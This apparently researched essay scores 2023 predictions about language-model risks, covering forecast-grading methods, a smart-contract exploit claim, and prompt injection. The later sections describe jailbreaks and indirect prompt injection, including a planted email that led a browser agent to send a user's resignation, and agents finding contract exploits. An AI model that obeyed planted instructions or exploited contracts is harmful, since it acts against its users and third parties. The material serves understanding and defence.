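# Scoring 2023 predictions about the risks of large language models

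## What people feared from language models in 2023

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, which lets it answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. OpenAI released one to the public as the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and a stronger one, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the next three months, scientists, company heads and campaigners warned that such programs would spread falsehoods, take people's jobs, help criminals and perhaps escape human control. Others replied that these warnings overlooked existing harms or overrated the technology. Nearly all of these people were making predictions, but few worded them so that anyone could later mark them right or wrong.

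### How the models work

Much of the cost of a model goes into pretraining, which Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens to autocomplete. A neural network, a web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections, takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training software then adjusts the connections slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After enough repetitions, the network can produce fluent and often well-informed text, but it still only continues the text it receives, so it may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions.

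OpenAI (2022) described the further training that turned such a network into ChatGPT. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second program that estimates which reply a person would prefer, and adjusted the chatbot until its replies scored well. This procedure does not check answers against the facts, and OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, called hallucinations. It also conceded that the chatbot would sometimes help with harmful requests despite its training to refuse them. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak.

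The effect of size mattered as much to the debate. A model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the error, C is the computation, and c is the error that remains however much computation is used. Researchers estimate a, b and c from smaller models; b is negative, so the error shrinks as C grows. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error by extending a curve from models that together used about 0.1% of GPT-4's resources. The curve does not show which skills will appear. Bowman noted that a model may fail at a task every time, while another trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale does it well. He compared investing in a larger model to buying "a mystery box". A company could be confident that its next model would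 be better but have little idea which skills would improve, so people in 2023 could hold very different expectations.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT was a modest technical advance. Critics writing in Communications of the ACM thought it was not much more powerful than earlier versions of GPT-3 and found that it made the same kinds of mistakes. But more than a million people tried it within days of its release on 30 November 2022. It was free, and anyone who could hold a conversation could use it.

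GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, was a larger step. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored around the bottom 10%. On a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%, and on short programming tasks it rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. The gains were uneven, with both models scoring 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature and below the fifth percentile in competitive programming.

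The bar exam figure overstated the model's performance. A 2023 re-analysis by Martinez, recounted in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), found that the comparison group came from the February sitting of the Illinois exam, which typically includes many people who failed in July. OpenAI published the model's faults alongside its scores, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits this practice with shaping later releases across the industry. But the company withheld the model's size, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety, so outsiders had to base their forecasts on test results and demonstrations.

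Many specialists revised their expectations. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that machine-learning researchers surveyed in mid-2022 had thought it would take years before a program could write an essay for a high-school history class. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, now spoke of "a certain kind of terror". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, told a US Senate committee that the leap had surprised him and many others.

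### The pause letter and the reply to it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but came out on 29 March, two weeks after GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit.

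In its open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute based its case on four questions. It asked whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

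The letter posed its four outcomes as questions, which are hard to score as predictions, and gave no date or probability for any of them. It came closest to a forecast in a passing phrase about the economic and political disruptions, "especially to democracy", that AI will cause. Its threshold was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the institute had cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone, wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

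On the day the letter came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the institute had chosen a speculative version of each instead of one that was already hurting people.

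On propaganda, they argued that getting people to see false material had always been harder than writing it. Models capable of writing it had been openly available for some time, but they had seen no prominent campaign that used one. They worried more about ordinary users trusting fluent text. The news site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they doubted that a model's scores on human exams revealed much about its usefulness at work. They expected a quieter change, in which power would move from workers to a few companies. They pointed to image generators built on artists' unpaid work and to people paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT.

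They worried about computer security rather than a loss of control over civilisation. Users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot. Once companies connected models to other software, attackers might use the models to steal personal data, shut systems down or spread worms across the internet. None of this required models more capable than those of March 2023.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought a pause was unworkable because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how was widespread, and a four-gigabyte model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred to regulate each use of a model through product-safety and consumer-protection law. Their reply made many forecasts, several of them easier to check than anything in the letter. Besides the claims about propaganda and hijacked assistants, they said that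 larger models were no longer the main source of progress, and that new abilities and risks would come mainly from connecting models to the outside world.

### From the first agents to the extinction statement

An agent is a model that developers connect to tools and allow to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. In April 2023 programmers were trying out the first popular agents, such as Auto-GPT. These were crude but working examples of something that had seemed a remote fear in the pause letter.

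On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) lists his reasons. His most immediate fear was that fake text and images would leave the average person unable to "know what is true anymore". He also feared that bad actors would misuse the technology and that it would replace more than drudge work; 9to5Google listed paralegals, personal assistants and translators among the jobs he meant. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) includes elections and war among his concerns.

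Unlike most of those issuing warnings, Hinton also gave a rough date. Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but in March 2023 he told CBS that "it may be 20 years or less". He had not signed the pause letter, but he too thought companies should not scale up their models further until they understood whether they could control them.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Goudarzi (2023) put the total at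 more than 350. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers deliberately kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The short text won wide agreement but forecast almost nothing, since it did not specify a mechanism, a probability or a year.

### Who was predicting, and by when

Five groups did most of the predicting, and they overlapped.

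People who feared catastrophe, among them Yudkowsky, Hinton, Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expected AI to overtake human abilities before anyone knew how to control it. Their central claim was usually no more precise about timing than "this century." Some specialists were also concerned. Bowman cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of 480 language-technology researchers agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the near term, the people who feared catastrophe mostly expected misuse. Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reports that he also listed biological weapons among the routes to large-scale harm.

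Researchers concerned with present harms had less need to give dates, because they were describing things that had already happened. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. The pause letter cites a 2021 paper on language models as "stochastic parrots" by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who responded to the letter in a joint statement two days after its release. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they backed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype". On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*,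 argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. The group did make one prediction about politics, which was that talk of extinction would draw attention away from existing harms and benefit the companies. Not everyone in the group dismissed the distant dangers, which Narayanan, quoted in Techdirt, called "valid long-term concerns" that others had used as a diversion.

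A third group thought the fears were overblown. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues for forecasting AI in the near term and against planning around distant forecasts, because there are more unknowns with every year ahead. Some sceptics did give long-range estimates. Later in 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, multiplied three small probabilities to estimate a one-in-ten-million chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century. The compilation *2023 in AI predictions* includes his estimate.

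Company leaders both warned about the technology and sold it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement while their laboratories kept building larger models. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, said in April that AI was more profound than fire or electricity, and he expected people to learn to harness it as they had fire. OpenAI had written that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training future systems. The Future of Life Institute quoted this and replied that the point had come. The companies described fairly exactly what their current models could do, but they gave few dates for anything else.

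Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in tournaments, mostly on world affairs. They answer questions that have a closing date and give their answers as numbers. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters and subject specialists in a late 2022 tournament both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100–180 million. In the same post, Cotra disagreed and predicted that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

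### Five families of claims

The 2023 claims fall into five groups by subject. OpenAI provides a starting point for each, because it had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before release and published much of what they found.

Claims about security weaknesses cover jailbreaks, hallucinations and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a web page or email as if its user had given them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and scored 19 percentage points higher on internal tests of factual accuracy. Jailbreaks still worked, however, and Bowman saw no consensus on whether developers would ever fully solve the underlying problem of steering a model.

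People disagreed about how much the cheap production of misinformation mattered. OpenAI's testers judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. Narayanan and Kapoor could have agreed and still denied that more people would be misled.

Forecasts about jobs were mostly broad. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect even work that requires years of education, such as legal services, over time. Neither OpenAI nor Hinton said how many jobs would disappear, or when.

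Fears about misuse and agents ranged from fraud to weapons to programs that act on their own. Given background on a target, GPT-4 could draft realistic phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, but it did poorly at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested early versions, found them ineffective at copying themselves to new computers and acquiring resources, so people who feared agents were predicting what later models would do.

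The last family, the speed of progress, was therefore important to all the others. In a spring 2022 survey that Bowman cites, 51% of language-technology researchers thought that some important problems would require structures that experts design by hand, which would limit what larger models alone could achieve. Bowman himself advised planning for continued fast progress. OpenAI went further and considered it plausible that AI would speed up technological development as a whole, including the development of better AI.

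## How a warning becomes a claim that can be scored

To score most of the 2023 warnings as right or wrong, a scorer has to add something to them, such as a date, a threshold or a way of measuring. Each addition can make the speaker look wiser or more foolish than the original words justify. The best protection is to work in a fixed order and to settle the test before looking up what happened.

### From the words to a verdict

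A grader starts by copying the speaker's exact words and noting when they appeared. Paraphrasing tends to make a claim sound more certain. Hinton said of general-purpose AI that "it may be 20 years or less", and restating this as "Hinton predicted human-level AI within 20 years" turns a possibility into a forecast. The date affects how much credit a correct claim gets, because someone writing in December 2023 had seen nine more months of events than someone writing in March.

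The grader then writes a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding which observation would make the claim true or false. A vague claim allows several criteria. For example, Hinton feared that the average person would not "know what is true anymore". A strict reading takes those words literally, and might require that most adults do no better than chance at telling real news reports from fake ones. A charitable reading takes the least he could fairly have meant, perhaps that fake images fool most people now and then. The grader scores the claim under both readings and reports both verdicts if they differ.

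Deadlines need the same care. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion "by 2025", which could mean before that year began or before it ended. Sometimes the grader has to infer a date. Yudkowsky, for example, asked whether the last person ever to become employable at intellectual work was born in 2016 or 2020. Jessica Taylor, who publishes yearly lists of AI predictions, included the remark in *2023 in AI predictions*. Taylor added 18 years to 2016, noted that adding 14 to 2020 gave the same year, and listed the remark under December 2034 with a warning that the timing was uncertain. The warning is necessary because Taylor inferred the date and Yudkowsky never agreed to it.

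Next comes the choice of evidence. A good source counts the thing the speaker forecast, and not something that merely tends to rise and fall with it. The grader should also find out what the source leaves out. Only then does the grader give a verdict, which is one of five:

- held up, if events met the criterion by the deadline;
- partly held up, if one substantial part of the claim came true and another did not;
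- failed, if events did not meet the criterion by the deadline, or can no longer do so in time;
- still open, if time remains and the outcome is in doubt;
- cannot be scored, if no fair reading gives a test, or if nobody has collected the evidence that the test needs.

A delay of a few months can be enough to make a strict reading of a forecast differ from a charitable one. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades as "False, but close" a 2024 forecast about a compact Chinese model that arrived one quarter late. That forecast would be "failed" on a strict reading and "held up" on a charitable one that forgives a short delay.

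Taylor also tightened one of her own claims in advance. In 2023 she had posted a word puzzle and predicted that by July 2025 chatbots would probably still fail at "something nearby" that people find easy. Almost anything might count as nearby, so she wrote seven more puzzles and kept them off the internet. She and a reader agreed that a model had to solve a puzzle without anyone pointing out its mistakes. She later graded the prediction false.

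### Scoring probabilities

These verdicts suit a claim that something will or will not happen, but not a forecast that gives an event a 70% chance, because 70% may have been a good estimate even if the event doesn't happen. Such forecasts need a numerical score, and two are in common use. In both, p is the probability the forecaster stated.

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, devised the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. It is (p − o)^2, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is never above 0, and closer to 0 is better.

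Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 30%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.9^2 = 0.81 and 0.3^2 = 0.09. The log score uses the probabilities they gave to the event not happening, 10% and 70%, so their log scores are ln(0.1), about −2.30, and ln(0.7), about −0.36. The more doubtful forecaster does better on both measures. The table also shows the scores they would have received if the event had happened.

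| Stated probability | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event does not happen | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |

One event is little evidence of how well either person forecasts. If one person gave each of ten events a 90% chance, the other gave each 30%, and nine happened, their average Brier scores would be 0.09 and 0.45. The first person's single miss would then be expected, because 90% forecasts imply about one miss in ten.

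Under both scores, forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance is q but states p. The forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − p)^2 + (1 − q)p^2, which simplifies to (p − q)^2 + q(1 − q). The forecaster can change only the term (p − q)^2, which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% should expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

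The log score also gives the best expected result for an honest answer. If a person believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this curve is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is its peak. The person who believes 70% should expect about −0.61 for saying 70% and −0.76 for saying 90%.

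If the penalty were the unsquared gap between p and the outcome, forecasters would learn to exaggerate. Someone who believed a claim was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. If an event does not happen, raising its forecast probability from 99% to 99.9% worsens the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but it worsens the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. A forecaster who states 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset. Neither score distinguishes well between very small probabilities. If a catastrophe does not happen, someone who gave it one chance in a thousand gets almost the same score as Ng would for one in ten million. It would take thousands of comparable events to tell the two forecasts apart.

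### The smart-contract forecast

In 2023 Jai Bhavnani, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, wrote that "90%+ of smart contracts will get exploited in the next 3 years" and that AIs would find the flaws. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out automatically, so a mistake in the code may let a stranger take the money. Taylor filed the claim under December 2026, which implies that Bhavnani posted it in about December 2023. The claim is on a list of 2023 predictions, so the three years end no later than 31 December 2026.

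The 90% is a share of contracts, not a probability, so putting 0.9 into the Brier formula would be a mistake. Bhavnani called it a "baseline expectation", which suggests that he thought it the most likely outcome, but he could have been 55% sure or 95% sure. If he had given a 60% chance that thieves would exploit at least nine in ten contracts, his Brier score would have been 0.36, because they did not. Since he gave no probability, a scorer can judge his claim true or false but cannot give it a Brier score.

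To test the share of contracts that thieves exploited, a grader needs the number exploited and the total number of contracts. In *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum*, Jin, Liu and Monperrus (2025) counted 41,199,792 contracts that were live on Ethereum at the end of 2024. Ethereum is the most popular blockchain for such programs. Most of these contracts are not separate pieces of work. Half were created by 11 accounts or programs, and the one that created the most, a "factory" contract that produces other contracts automatically, had made 4.3 million.

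On a strict reading, all these contracts count, so thieves would have had to exploit about 37 million on Ethereum alone. The public archive DeFiHackLabs collects attacks that researchers have reconstructed in working code. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive holds 871 attacks across all blockchains, including 359 on Ethereum between July 2017 and June 2026. The Ethereum attacks amount to about one for every 115,000 live contracts there, over a period three times as long as Bhavnani's.

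The archive is incomplete, because small thefts often go unrecorded and one attack can drain several contracts. But each of the 359 attacks would have had to hit more than 100,000 contracts for the total to reach 37 million. Other counts use different rules and give totals of a similar size. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) analysed 218 documented incidents from January 2022 to March 2026, while CertiK's *Hack3d*, a yearly review by a blockchain security company, lists 240 incidents in 2025 that involved flaws in code. The differences between these counts would matter for scoring a forecast of 300 exploits a year, but not for one of tens of millions.

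A charitable reading would leave out the empty copies and count only contracts with real money at stake. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research project with Anthropic, built a sample that comes close to this. They began with the 9,437,874 contracts deployed on another blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, between April and October 2025. They kept those that issued a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had published their code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. That left 2,849 contracts, about 0.03% of the total.

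On 3 October 2025, agents based on two leading models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, searched simulated copies of all 2,849 contracts and found exploitable flaws in two, or 0.07%. Bhavnani's claim would require flaws in more than 2,560. The sample leaves out many kinds of contract, including some that hold far more money, and stronger agents would probably find more flaws. Even so, the test is generous to his claim, because it counts flaws that an agent could exploit in a simulation, whereas he forecast actual exploits.

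Xiao and colleagues also report that the ten models they tested had between them exploited 207 of 405 contracts, or 51%. The researchers chose these contracts because thieves had already exploited all of them in real life. The 51% therefore measures the models' skill at attacking contracts with known weaknesses, not how many contracts are weak, and a hurried grader could mistake it for good progress towards 90%.

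The amount of money lost is an equally poor substitute. 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts cryptocurrency losses in the first ten months of 2026 at a record $9.2 billion. That total is weak evidence that Bhavnani was close, because about $6.3 billion of it came from a single theft in October from an online wallet of the exchange Binance. Wallet breaches again made up most of the losses in November, when 11 of them accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million lost, according to Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*. Losses from flaws in contracts have sometimes fallen. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) puts them at $87.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, a third of the figure a year earlier, and attributes most of that quarter's losses to failures in how people controlled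 access to funds.

Bhavnani's statement that AIs would find the flaws is harder to check. DL News, which covers the cryptocurrency industry, reports that security researchers still have no way to establish whether AI played a part in an exploit. This would be a serious problem for the grader if thieves had exploited nine contracts in ten. They exploited a smaller share, so the grader can mark the prediction wrong without knowing whether AI was involved.

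The verdict is "failed" on both readings, even with a few weeks remaining, because no wave of thefts could plausibly close so large a gap. If attackers broke every contract made by Ethereum's 11 largest creators, they would still reach only half of the total. Bhavnani was right about the direction of the technology. On contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended, the agents' success rate rose from 2% to about 56% in a year. A 2023 prediction that AI would learn to break smart contracts would have earned "held up", but Bhavnani made a much larger claim about how many contracts attackers would break.

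### What distorts a scorecard

A list of predictions can give a skewed picture even if each one is scored carefully. Bold forecasts are more fun to read than dull ones, so people are more likely to repeat them and put them on lists. Taylor's method partly guards against this. When she sees a prediction, she sets an email reminder for its due date, and each year she compiles the predictions in date order. She therefore chooses most of her claims before anyone knows the outcome, though only from the predictions she happens to see.

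One reader of *2023 in AI predictions* complained that the list concentrated on people who expected human-level AI soon, and suggested that picking one side's forecasts would introduce a bias. Taylor replied that a long wait seemed to her to be the default view, while many people around her were making specific predictions of a short one. She then added several sceptics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who expected human-level AI to take centuries. The claims she collected about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, but in *2025 in AI predictions* she called her collection a convenience sample and acknowledged that people who make striking short-range predictions are more likely to expect striking results.

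Recording bold forecasts more often than cautious ones can make a field look much less accurate than it was. Suppose that 20 people out of 100 predict a dramatic event within two years, the other 80 predict that it will not happen, and it does not. Only one forecaster in five was wrong, but if a collector records all 20 bold forecasts and only five of the cautious ones, four out of five forecasts on the list will be wrong. Timing makes the distortion worse because a forecast that something will happen within two years can fail after two years, while a forecast that it will not happen before 2043 cannot succeed until 2043.

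The remedy is to set a rule for what goes on the list, such as every dated prediction that a named group of people published in certain months. One of Taylor's readers proposed software that would collect and grade the predictions of about 100 prominent commentators. That would still miss people who don't post predictions, including those who think "nothing much will change" is too obvious to say. Forecasting tournaments handle this better because the organisers ask every participant the same questions.

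Graders also know how things turned out and can easily choose the definition that fits an opinion they already hold. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this "False in the relevant sense" because she did not think the number of lines was a relevant measure. She may well be right, but nobody had fixed the measure beforehand, and another grader could have counted lines.

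Writing the criteria when the prediction is made, as with the rules for Taylor's hidden puzzles, prevents this. It is too late to do that for most claims from 2023, but a grader can still write down both readings before gathering evidence, and give the claim to a second person without the speaker's name. It also helps to state the figure that would have reversed the verdict, such as the 37 million for smart contracts. Even with these steps, a grader in 2026 still knows what happened over the past three years.

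Undated claims cause a different kind of unfairness. Bhavnani gave a number and a period, so his prediction could be tested, and it failed. The one-sentence statement on extinction gave neither, so it cannot count against the people who signed it. If a grader drops such claims, the most precise speakers tend to look the least reliable. It is better to keep them in the total under "cannot be scored". If a commentator made ten claims, of which four could be tested and three held up, the record would then show three correct, one wrong and six that cannot be scored, rather than a 75% success rate.

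People may prevent a harm because they believed the warning about it. Bhavnani ended his post with "We need solutions." If developers had listened and repaired millions of contracts, it would be unfair to score his warning as "failed." People do take protective action. When the agents run by Xiao and colleagues found a flaw in one contract, an anonymous volunteer moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. Xiao and colleagues point out that the same agents could also repair flaws. Bobadilla and colleagues studied 28 past attacks on Ethereum and showed that adding one rule to each contract's code would have blocked all of them.

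To judge whether a warning prevented the harm it predicted, a grader can measure the danger separately from the damage. The test of 2,849 contracts does this, because the agents looked for weaknesses whether or not a thief had exploited them. They found very few, which counts against the idea that most contracts were in danger until someone intervened. However, developers may have used AI to remove flaws before they deployed the contracts. Contracts deployed before December 2023 give a better comparison, because many of them could not benefit from later repairs. An Ethereum contract's code cannot change after deployment, though some contracts pass their work to other code that can. Attackers had three years and improving tools to use against these older contracts, yet the archive shows only a few hundred attacks on Ethereum contracts of any age.

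That comparison makes it unlikely that prevention explains why Bhavnani's prediction did not come true. Most warnings have no such comparison, and nobody can rerun the years after 2023 without the warnings. Forecasters could reduce this problem by stating their conditions. For example, they could predict that thieves will exploit a certain share of contracts if developers keep testing them as they do now. If developers then changed how they test, the right label for the prediction would be "cannot be scored".

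## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and false answers

Early in 2023, security researchers warned that nobody knew how to prevent jailbreaks or prompt injection, and they expected both weaknesses to last. People disagreed more about false answers, or hallucinations. The head of one AI company expected them to be mostly gone by 2025.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

Engineers met a similar problem in the 1990s with SQL, the language websites use to query their databases. An attacker could type text into a web form, and the database would run part of it as a command. Engineers fixed this by having the website send its own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

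Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and the material they are working on. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page the model is working on all become one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The model calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to judge a CV that contains an instruction to recommend the candidate. A human reader would see that the instruction is part of the CV and has no authority. A well-trained model usually treats it that way too, but its design does not guarantee this.

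Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C regards these methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. They make a planted instruction less likely to work, but can't rule it out the way the fix for SQL injection did.

Jailbreaks exploit a similar limit, because training makes a refusal likely but not certain. The user attempts a jailbreak to misuse the model, but is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

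### The warnings of early 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* for attacks whose instructions come from a third party. They published the paper in February and revised it in May. They tested Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, and mock applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat asked users for personal details, promoted fraudulent links, gave false summaries of search results and sometimes stopped answering. The researchers planted nothing on public websites, so they put no outsiders at risk. They did not measure how often the attacks succeeded, but reported that many worked on the first try.

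They found it hard to imagine a foolproof defence. A simple filter might miss a disguised instruction, and a filter advanced enough to interpret the instruction might follow it. They also expected the risk to grow as developers gave models more autonomy.

In April, MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* reported that there was "no known fix" for chatbots' security flaws. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, expected assistants connected to the internet to be "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective". Microsoft's head of AI security conceded that the company had no "silver bullet". Arvind Narayanan, who had replied to the pause letter in March, showed how easy prompt injection was by getting a GPT-4 system to add a remark about cows to his biography.

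Simon Willison, an independent software developer, gave the clearest account of why partial defences would disappoint. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) wrote on 14 April that plenty of filters worked 95% of the time, but that attackers would find the remaining 5%. The arithmetic supports his claim. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^n, which passes 50% at 14 attempts and 90% at 45. Real attackers may need fewer attempts because they learn from their failures, though a company that notices the attempts can block the attackers sooner.

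Willison also thought the seriousness of the problem depended on what the model could do. A translation program that an attacker tricks into talking like a pirate harms nobody. But he wrote that prompt injection becomes "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability" once developers let models send email, search private records or run code.

These warnings combine three claims: that nobody would find a complete fix, that tools and autonomy would make the problem worse, and that the result would be a disaster. Each could be true without the next, so they need separate verdicts.

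### No complete fix

"No known fix" described the situation in April 2023, so strictly speaking it was not a prediction. Read charitably, it meant that the weakness would last for years, which can be checked against later events.

In December 2025 David C wrote that developers might never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they had eliminated SQL injection. He advised organisations to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to online scams and judged it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission is especially credible because OpenAI was promoting Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, and would have benefited from announcing a solution.

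In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack agents through indirect prompt injection. They would have little reason to do so if developers had fixed the vulnerability.

The claim that there would be no complete fix and Willison's narrower claim about filters therefore both **held up**. David C gives much the same reason as Willison did, which is that attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will always miss some. The verdict covers the period to the end of 2026 and does not show that a fix is impossible, because somebody could still invent a kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart.

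Engineers have made more progress in limiting what a confused model can do. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the developers Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, the system should reduce the model's permissions to those it would give that person. A company would not let a stranger send messages from an employee's account, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to send them either. Ordinary software can enforce this rule regardless of what the model outputs.

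The rule makes an assistant less useful, because much of what people want from one is to read messages and act on them. Willison complained in 2023 that the most ambitious things he wanted to build lost their appeal if he could not protect them. David C more bluntly suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Tools made the problem worse

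OpenAI tested the agent in its Atlas browser by training a second model to attack it. The attacking model proposed an attack, used a simulation to see how the agent would respond, and revised the attack before trying it. OpenAI reported that this model could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

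A chatbot without tools could have written a resignation letter but not sent it. David C states the general rule that prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. OpenAI acknowledged that its agent mode "expands the security threat surface", because the agent reads material from many untrusted sources and can take most of the actions its user can.

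Outsiders found similar problems soon after OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that several people had posted successful attacks on social media, and later described demonstrations by security researchers. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable.

The claim that tools would make prompt injection more dangerous **held up**. Willison and Greshake's team predicted how much harm an attack could do, and the demonstrations measure that. A stricter reading would require a rise in successful attacks per user, or in the share of users who lose money. Demonstrations can't show whether either has risen, because researchers choose what to attack and publish mainly their successes.

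### The predicted disaster

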